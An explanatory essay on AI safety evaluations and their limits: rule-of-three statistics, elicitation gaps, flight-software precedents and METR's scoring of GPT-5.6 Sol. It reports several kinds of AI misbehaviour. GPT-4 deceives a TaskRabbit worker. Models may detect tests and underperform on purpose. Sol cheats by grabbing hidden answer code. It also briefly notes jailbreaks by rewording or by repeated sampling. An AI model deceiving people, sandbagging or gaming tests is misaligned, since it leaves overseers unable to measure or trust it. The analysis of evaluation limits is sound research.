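# Does AI regulation built on safety testing create false confidence?

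## What safety tests can show, and how law came to rely on them

Under evaluation-centred regulation of artificial intelligence, the main safety requirement is that developers test their models and report the results or act on them. It applies mostly to the largest general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and coding assistants. The severe dangers it targets are help with making biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and systems that escape the control of the people who run them. The European Union's AI Act includes testing duties, and lawmakers in the United States have adopted or proposed their own.

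Supporters regard testing as the natural first step because regulators cannot govern a danger that nobody has looked for. Critics answer that a test can reveal a danger but cannot show that there is none, so a model that passes may look safer than anyone knows it to be. Both could be right, and whether testing creates false confidence depends largely on what the test rules out and what the law lets a developer do after passing it.

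An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One early example is the game Make-me-say, part of Google DeepMind's work on measuring manipulation. The model chats with a person who does not know about the game and tries to get them to say a word that the researchers chose beforehand. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) mentions it among the first evaluations aimed at very large harms. The game is a proxy task, a safe and measurable stand-in for harmful manipulation, which would be unethical to test directly.

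Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. OpenAI and a group of red-teamers tested how well GPT-4 could carry out cybersecurity operations and whether it could buy certain chemical compounds. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, did pre-deployment testing, meaning it tested GPT-4 before its wider release. It looked for signs that the model could sustain and copy itself without human help, and while doing so used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit.

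Shevlane and colleagues distinguish tests of what a model can do from tests of its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. They expect propensity to be much harder to test. A model may produce text saying that it does not object to being shut down, but a tester can infer little from this about how it would behave if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

### The proposals of 2023

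In 2023, two papers with authors from the leading AI companies, universities and policy institutes made tests like these central to their plans for governing AI. Shevlane and colleagues compared AI with food, drugs, airliners and cars, where safety rules already depend on tools for assessing new products. They proposed using evaluation results to help decide whether to train or release a model, how tightly to guard it against theft, and what to tell outsiders about it.

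In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the case for testing AI models before release. Most AI regulation at the time focused on the setting in which people use a system, such as policing or power grids. That approach misses a model whose dangerous ability nobody suspects. Specific abilities can appear abruptly as developers train larger models, and users go on finding new ones for months afterwards, for instance by asking a model to reason step by step. Once a model is released, others may copy or steal it. The paper therefore proposed that developers assess each new model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, tie the terms of release to the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment as new information arrived. A government authority could enforce this with fines. For the riskiest systems it could require a licence, much as a drug company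 may sell a medicine only after proper trials. In a survey the paper cites, 98% of 51 experts agreed that the most ambitious laboratories should run risk assessments and dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment.

Companies adopted the same design in their own policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with comparable frameworks. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, says dangerous-capability evaluations have become central to understanding catastrophic risk from AI, but criticizes the best-known ones for testing isolated abilities in scenarios that researchers designed.

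Advocates of safety testing in 2023 already knew about the problem that later critics raised. Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and listed "overtrust" among its limitations. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that there are too many possible tasks to test them all.

### The asymmetry

When a model completes a task, testers know that it can, but when it fails, they know only that it failed with those prompts, tools and number of tries. Another team might get further. The effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and there is no agreed way to tell when they have done enough. A success therefore sets a lower bound on the model's ability, but a clean result, meaning a test in which the danger did not show up, does not set an upper bound on what the model could do under other conditions.

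The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point about ordinary software before modern AI. In a lecture text called *On the reliability of programs*, he wrote that testing serves "very effectively to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". He repeated it in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), calling testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that bugs are absent. People usually quote the remark as a maxim, but Dijkstra also gave an argument for it.

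Dijkstra argued that if people treat a machine as a black box, feeding in inputs and checking outputs, they can become convinced it works only by trying every input. His university's computer multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, trying them all would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 30,000 years. The machine would perform a negligible fraction of them in its whole working life. He thought testing a sample wouldn't be enough, because it would miss whole classes of critical cases.

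According to the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Dijkstra himself accepted that someone could prove a function correct by testing it on all its inputs, if it had only finitely many. Nobody can test every input to a model that accepts any text in any language.

Dijkstra also concluded that programmers should stop treating the program as a black box. They should use its internal structure to reason about the cases they had not tried, and write only programs simple enough for such reasoning. This remedy is largely unavailable for today's AI models, because developers shape them through training instead of writing them line by line, and find out what they can do by testing them. Shevlane and colleagues hoped that researchers would learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings, but they described this as an ambition.

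The analogy with software can mislead because a bug may affect only one input out of trillions, whereas an ability, or the lack of one, tends to show across many related tasks. Anderljung and colleagues give, as their example of a model with no severe risk, a chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions and only some secondary-school ones. Few people would worry that this chatbot could design a pathogen. Failure by a wide margin is good evidence that a model lacks a harmful ability, and some testers now build rule-out tests on that principle. They choose tasks so much easier than the harmful one that a model which fails them almost certainly cannot do the harm. The evidence is weaker when a model fails narrowly, or when the test is only loosely connected with the harm. The numerical confidence that a clean result supports depends on how many times testers tried and how closely their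 trials resemble real use.

### What a clean result takes for granted

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, based an argument about law on this difficulty in two short papers from late 2024. They ask what else would have to be true for a clean test result to support the conclusion that a model is safe.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) starts from the usual procedure, in which evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for each, and try to get the model to perform them. If it cannot, the developer treats it as safe to release. That conclusion holds only if the list of threats is complete, including routes to harm that the evaluators did not think of but the model might. The proxy tasks must also be valid, meaning that any system able to do the dangerous thing can also do the proxy. If a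 model could cause the harm another way, failing the proxy does not show that it cannot cause the harm, however carefully the evaluators ran the test. Evaluators must also draw out the model's abilities fully, or at least as fully as anyone who might misuse it could.

Developers also use evaluations to decide whether it is safe to train the next model, which requires more assumptions. They plan to watch for precursor abilities, milder ones that should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop or add safeguards when they find them. This works if the precursors are prerequisites, if the gap between precursor and danger is wide, and if evaluators test often enough to catch a model inside that gap. Barnett and Thiergart grant that some sequences are predictable, since a model will learn basic programming before it can write code with a subtle back door. But they see no general method for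 showing that warning signs must come first. A single underlying improvement could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together. Forecasters also have no record of correct predictions, and they may not see enough generations of models to build one before a dangerous model appears.

The severity of these problems depends on who would do the harm. For misuse by humans, Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about threats, proxies and elicitation. Evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, and a developer can help by giving them versions of the model without safety training and letting them train it further on the dangerous task. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Even with the advantage, they might find fewer dangerous uses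 than national intelligence services would.

When the risk is a model acting on its own, evaluators have to anticipate the model itself. It might find routes to harm that no human considered, or recognise a test and perform badly on purpose. Retraining can reveal an ability that humans can already demonstrate, such as exploiting a known kind of software flaw, but nobody can supply training examples of a technique that no human has discovered. Traps that tempt a model to misbehave are one-sided, like every other test. They can reveal bad intentions but cannot rule them out, since a model that declines may only have spotted the trap. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that they know of no way, even in theory, to confirm that a model's propensities are safe.

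The evidence for these claims is uneven. They support the claim about elicitation with a concrete example, GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on one hacking benchmark rose sharply when another team gave it better tools. For the claim about warning signs, they report no case of a dangerous ability that appeared without warning. They argue that nobody has shown this to be impossible, and whether that is enough depends on who should bear the burden of proof.

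In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that tests can show with certainty that a model has an ability, and that safeguards must at least cover any ability shown. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions of the same type, though its performance on a real network remains a guess. Evaluations also add to the science of how abilities develop, and can warn society about jobs that machines are about to take over. They can mark "the latest point at which action must be taken", and although they sometimes miss dangers, the warnings they do give are still worth heeding.

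They propose that the law require developers who rely on evaluations to publish the assumptions behind them, with reasons for believing each one, and that outside experts review those reasons. Development would have to stop if the tests showed too high a probability of danger, if the reasons were missing, or if the experts found them inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

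This rule is drastic, given Barnett and Thiergart's own view that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified. Applied as written, it would halt work on any high-risk system whose safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use) rests on clean results. Readers who think catastrophe unlikely will see it as a moratorium, and Barnett and Thiergart would probably not object much to that description. A legislature could, however, adopt the disclosure requirement without the halt, obliging developers to publish their assumptions and leaving the consequences to a regulator. Even that would make it harder to overstate what a clean result shows.

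### Three different complaints

People who say that testing creates false confidence may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of support.

Safety tests can reveal a dangerous behavior but cannot prove that none exists. This logical limit applies to every test of a black box with too many inputs to try, whatever the law provides, and advocates of testing accept it. It does not by itself show that anyone is falsely confident, because a regulator who treats a clean result as weak evidence makes no mistake.

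The claimed legal effect is that once a statute requires a test, officials, customers or courts treat a model that passes as one that somebody has found to be safe. This is a claim about how people read results and how lawmakers draft rules. Shevlane and colleagues feared that excessive faith in evaluations would lead companies to release risky models. Anderljung and colleagues warned that shallow audits and red-teaming give false assurance, and Barnett and Thiergart asked lawmakers to write the limits of testing into the rules. All of them present the effect as a danger to guard against, but none offers a case in which it happened, so the evidence has to come from the statutes and from events.

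The political claim is that testing takes the place of stronger measures. Legislators who pass a testing law may feel they have dealt with the matter, and the burden of proof may shift from developers, who might have had to show that a model is safe, to critics, who must show that it is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart give reasons to expect effects in both directions, and logic alone cannot settle which will prevail. They worry that a bad result will bring commercial and political pressure to find a quick fix, or to dismiss the finding because the science of evaluation is young. They also expect alarming results to give people with different views a shared point of reference and so help build support for stricter rules.

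### Four questions to put to a rule

Whether a law invites these mistakes depends largely on its text. The relevant parts cover what must be tested, who does the testing, and what happens after a bad or clean result.

Deciding what developers must test involves choosing the version of the model, the tools it can use and the timing of the test, as well as the dangers to look for. Tests of a finished model with its safety training in place reveal little about the same model without that training, and a model with access to software tools may do things that it cannot do alone. If a company uses a powerful model internally for months before release, a test just before release comes too late for some of the risk. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that internal deployment might need its own evaluation beforehand.

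A developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it, and Shevlane and colleagues say that nothing can replace them. But the same staff could train a model to pass the tests, and they compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company engineered its cars to do well under test. Outside testers can avoid that conflict of interest, but they need expertise, time, money and enough access to find what the company's staff could find. Barnett and Thiergart propose that third parties test first, followed by the developer, and that third parties then test again and review the developer's work.

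A bad test result may lead to anything from a line in a report to a ban on release. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a developer should not deploy a model with severe risks it cannot reliably reduce, and should guard the model against theft and consider deleting it. A rule that only requires companies to publish results lets them decide what to do about a bad one.

Drafters pay less attention to clean test results, though these are where false confidence would arise. Anderljung and colleagues took some care with them, separating models that assessors judge very unlikely to pose severe risks, even after later improvements, from models in which assessors have found no severe risk but remain notably uncertain. For the uncertain group, they suggested limiting the transfer of model weights to high-risk parties and monitoring closely for perhaps a year. If no clear evidence of severe risk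 appeared in that time, the model could move into the "no severe risk" class. This is defensible because a year of use by a large public tests a model much harder than most laboratories can, but it still turns a failure to find danger into an official finding of safety. A rule that reclassified models after a few weeks of testing by the developer's own staff would be much harder to justify.

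## How much a test with no failures proves

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 prompts and it never misbehaves. They can be confident that it misbehaves on fewer than one in ten such prompts, because a model that failed that often would almost certainly have done so during the test. They can be much less confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. If the prompts are a random sample, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in a thousand.

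If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent (the outcome of one does not change the odds on the next), the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians discard any value of p that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. It is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

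After 1,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, that limit is 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but a model that fails 0.1% of the time, or 1,000 times a day, would pass the same test about 37% of the time. Testers would need three million trials with no failures to lower the limit to one in a million.

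In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the same rule to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or complications for their keyhole operations.

### Moving the odds

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a regulator may want to know how far a clean result should change their mind. Kaur (2026) calculates this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. Kaur doesn't claim the mathematics is new, and anyone can check it. The harm rates it uses are more open to dispute, because few companies publish any.

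Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under "elevated risk" it produces harmful output at a rate p₁, and under "acceptable risk" at a lower rate p₀. Most of the examples set p₀ at half of p₁, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

To measure how much a test with no failures proves, divide the probability of that result if risk is elevated by its probability if risk is not elevated. A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts when risk is elevated and 0.05% when it is not, a clean run on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who put the chance of elevated risk at 50% before the test should now put it at about 44%.

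Turning the formula around gives the number of prompts that testers need to push the ratio down to a chosen target, τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)] ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀)

If the acceptable rate is zero and τ is 0.05, this reduces to the rule of three. With an elevated rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds that the rate is elevated, and 458 cut them to a tenth. AdvBench has enough prompts for both. The number of prompts needed grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer.

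| | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Clean prompts needed to cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Chance that a model with this harm rate passes 520 prompts cleanly | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |

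*Columns give the elevated harm rate. In the first three rows the acceptable rate is half of it. Figures from Kaur.*

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. That regulator should release the model only if a clean test result cuts the odds that it is unsafe at least a hundredfold.

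Kaur assumes testers could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. A test of that size with no failures can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur thinks developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks. At a rate just under this boundary, a model used a million times a day would still fail about a dozen times a day. Kaur doesn't claim that models help with chemical or biological weapons at rates below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well.

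Kaur also checked the sizes of eight public test suites against these requirements. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5% when the true harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts, and seven of the eight have at least that many. At a rate of 0.1% it needs about 3,000, but the largest has only 2,100. If one model misbehaves 1% of the time and another half as often, the suites' chances of detecting the difference range from 15% to 59%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

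Kaur did not run the suites on any model. The audit is calculated from each suite's size and an assumed harm rate. It also applies the same calculation to different kinds of test. The 250 prompts it counts for XSTest are harmless ones that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit shows that the suites are too small to provide much evidence about rare harms, but it does not show how well they provoke common ones.

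### A clean sheet against a single failure

When a harm is common enough that testers should expect to see it, they learn a lot from not seeing it. For such harms, Kaur's result is evidence against the slogan that tests never show absence. At a 1% elevated rate, an AdvBench run with no harmful outputs provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one.

At that rate, however, the single failure is also evidence of safety. A model with elevated risk should fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure fits the acceptable model better. A single failure points towards danger only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, and a clean run is stronger evidence than that failure only if the rate is above about 0.13%. At 0.01%, the single failure is about 26 times as strong. Kaur's result does correct the slogan, but a clean run outweighs a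 real warning only within this narrow range.

All of this concerns how often a model fails, which is a separate question from whether it can produce a harmful output at all. On the second question, Kaur agrees that a failure testers can reproduce is close to decisive evidence that it can, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't. Frequency is probably the right thing to measure for insults or bad medical advice, but a single working set of instructions for making a pathogen could be enough to do serious harm.

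What a test proves also depends on the failure rate that counts as acceptable. In the example with 138 and 458 prompts, the acceptable model still misbehaves 0.5% of the time, which is 5,000 times a day at a million uses a day. A regulator might tolerate that rate for rudeness, but if a law said "tests must show acceptable risk" without giving a number, the developer would choose it.

### What the arithmetic assumes

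The formulas count every prompt as an independent trial. But benchmark writers usually produce prompts from a modest number of templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones. That is still enough to halve the odds at a 1% rate, but cutting them tenfold would take 458.

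Readers of company reports can rarely make this correction. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response scored as more harmful than a plain refusal. Its testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials.

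Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal once may draw a harmful answer later. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, an automated judge rated 1.6% of the answers harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Larger commercial models may do better, but an attacker can exploit the same effect in any model whose answers are partly random. If a prompt works one time in 10,000, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

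The test prompts also have to resemble real use, because the rule of three limits the failure rate only for prompts like those tested. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. This gap matters less than it might seem, because benchmark writers want to imitate attackers, and most users are not attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

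The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the middle one adds any answer that isn't a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish. A developer who picks the definition after seeing the results can change the estimate a lot. Under Kaur's formulas, a sensitive scoring rule also makes testing more powerful, because it counts more answers as failures, which makes them common enough for a feasible test to catch.

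The arithmetic also assumes that the model does not adapt to the test. A model may have learned to refuse particular phrasings, and attackers have got past such refusals by putting the request in the past tense or another language. If a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, a thousand clean trials may show little more than how it behaves when tested.

Better tests can make up for a small number of trials. Kaur generalises the formula by replacing the two harm rates with the chance that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds of danger ninefold, which would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a 0.1% harm rate. If they are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns together cut the odds by less than that. These figures are illustrative. To measure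 real ones, testers would have to try their methods on a model they know is dangerous, and published attack success rates usually give only one of the two chances. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the red-teamers adjust each prompt based on the last.

### The precedent of flight software

Engineers who work on safety-critical software ran into a similar limit in the early 1990s. Civil aircraft were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to confirm a closely related target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before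 failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also considered whether engineers could predict reliability from the rate at which bugs disappear. They fitted a trend line to data from six programs and extended it to the required reliability. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

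Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by considering an observer with no prior opinion of the system. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. To give it a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would first need to see it run for a billion hours without a failure. An observer with strong prior grounds for trusting the system needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those grounds. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a company's method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding the next time.

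AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and don't have to simulate a flight. Butler and Finelli themselves made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the scoring was right. The same doubts apply to AI benchmarks.

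Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article discusses their objection to the way an aviation software standard, DO-178B, dealt with requirements that nobody could verify. They paraphrased the standard's position as "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". To their frustration, people then cited their argument to defend the standard, reasoning that if proof was infeasible, certification without it must be right. Littlewood and Strigini thought it would be more honest for authorities to refuse to deploy the system, deploy it while admitting that their confidence was limited, or set a less demanding requirement and openly defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk. They also denied having set any universal limit on what testing could establish, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

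According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Developers may be able to estimate how likely a rare failure is before they see one. Most tests record only whether each prompt drew a harmful answer, but a prompt that the model refuses once still has some chance of drawing a harmful answer on another try, and testers can often measure that chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these measurements to predict the highest such chance in a much larger set of prompts.

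They start by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model gives the harmful response. They convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then among the riskiest prompts the logarithm of S tends to follow a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

With a test of 1,000 prompts, a developer can estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the log of the fraction that score above s is about a·s + b, and the developer fits a and b to the ten highest scores. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then about −(log n + b)/a, and n can be much larger than the number of prompts in the test.

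Jones and colleagues tried this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, forecasts of the riskiest prompt were that close 72% of the time, though some were far off. Its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues worry most about forecasts that are too low, which they say give developers "a false sense of security".

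Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword in place of useful instructions. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas companies handle billions of requests. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and that attackers do not adjust to the model. They acknowledge all of this, and also that a line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the test.

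*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later tested the method on user prompts labelled "toxic", with less encouraging results. It forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive word is very different from a weapon recipe, but the prompts came from real people, and every error understated the risk.

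Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their rare failures become easier to predict. In two artificial settings, a password game and a simulated maze with traps, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. Angell and colleagues steer a model's internal activity to make a harmful version of it, sample from that version, and correct mathematically for the distortion. This let them estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for similar prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for another rare behaviour, extreme consumption of computing resources, in twelve models, but these too hold only for a stated reference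 set of prompts.

These methods can turn a clean result into an estimated failure rate, which is more useful to a regulator than a pass. But they still depend on the test including the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a kind of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million and makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably not include one, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts is little guide to its behaviour on these, no statistical method can predict the failures from the test data.

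## One model, several scores: how results depend on the tester and on the model

Even a thousand trials without a failure are evidence about a model only if the trials gave it a fair chance to fail. In 2024, two teams ran the same model on the same test of hacking skill. One reported a score close to zero, and the other a perfect score.

### The same test with better tools

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, includes a test of whether language models can exploit a buffer overflow. A program has this flaw if it copies input into a fixed space in memory without checking the length, so that overlong input overwrites the memory next to it. The researchers generated short programs with the flaw, showed a model the code, and asked for an input that would change a neighbouring number to a value in a set range. Changing it to any other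 value earned half marks. GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, averaged 0.05 out of 1.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, repeated the test with several models, and no answer earned more than half marks. GPT-4 Turbo had therefore probably solved none of the tasks completely, so its 5% score should not be read as 5% of the programs exploited. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models available at the time were unlikely to disrupt either hacking or the defence against it.

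Glazunov and Brand thought the test unrealistically hard. The model was given a whole source file and had to answer without writing out its reasoning or trying the answer on the program. Human specialists guess, run the program, see what happens and guess again. Glazunov and Brand built a system, Project Naptime, that let a model do the same. The model could look up parts of the code, run small scripts for calculations, and watch the program's memory in a debugger. The system checked automatically whether an attempt had worked, so the model could make several separate attempts.

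| Model and set-up | One try | Ten tries | Twenty tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Naptime | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original prompt | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Naptime | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

*Average buffer-overflow scores out of 1, counting the best of the tries. Figures from Glazunov and Brand.*

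The table shows the effect of tools separately from the effect of repetition. Twenty tries with the original prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.5 with further tries, because the model was only reaching half-mark answers by chance. With the tools, it scored 0.71 in one try. Running the original prompt ten thousand times would have given a tester a very precise estimate of how the model performed without the tools it needed for the task.

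Naptime did little to improve GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores. The model may have been too weak to use the tools, but the prompt may also have held it back, since it left out that the task was to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, the twenty-try score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected a similar gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo. So the better test had also underestimated some models, and no one could have known this from its results alone.

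Test scores can also be too high. On a second set of tasks, where the model had to make a program crash, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some programs crashed on much simpler input than the test's designers had intended, and when they removed this shortcut, the score fell to 0.55.

Bhatt and colleagues may still have been right about the danger. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed substantial progress before they would matter to professional security researchers, because a real system, unlike an exercise, is not guaranteed to contain a bug. But the score of 0.05 would have been a bad reason for a regulator to accept that conclusion.

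Developers can also miss abilities by testing the wrong version of a model. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* reports that most companies don't test versions specially trained to show how far a model can go on a dangerous task, such as designing a novel bioweapon. Only OpenAI has committed to doing so, and there is little evidence that it has followed through. Safeguards can hide abilities too. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones on biology tests because their developers have trained or equipped them to refuse risky tasks. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the newer models know less biology.

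### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026), the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, got three very different results from one set of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. It was measuring the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

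Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it obtained hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Marking them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remained on the longest tasks.

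All three scoring rules have drawbacks. Marking a cheated task as a failure could understate the model's skill, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Marking it as a success credits the model with programming it did not do, though a regulator might well be interested in its ability to get at files it was not supposed to see. The choice of rule also changes how Sol compares with its rivals. According to Transformer, Sol's 11.3 hours puts it about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

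METR had already warned in May, on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two of Sol's three readings are far above that limit, and so is much of the interval around the lowest one. METR considered none of the three readings robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The inference may well be sound, but it depends on the developer's own figures and on the trend continuing. An official who heard only that METR had tested the model and found it below the threshold would overestimate how much the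 conclusion rested on METR's test.

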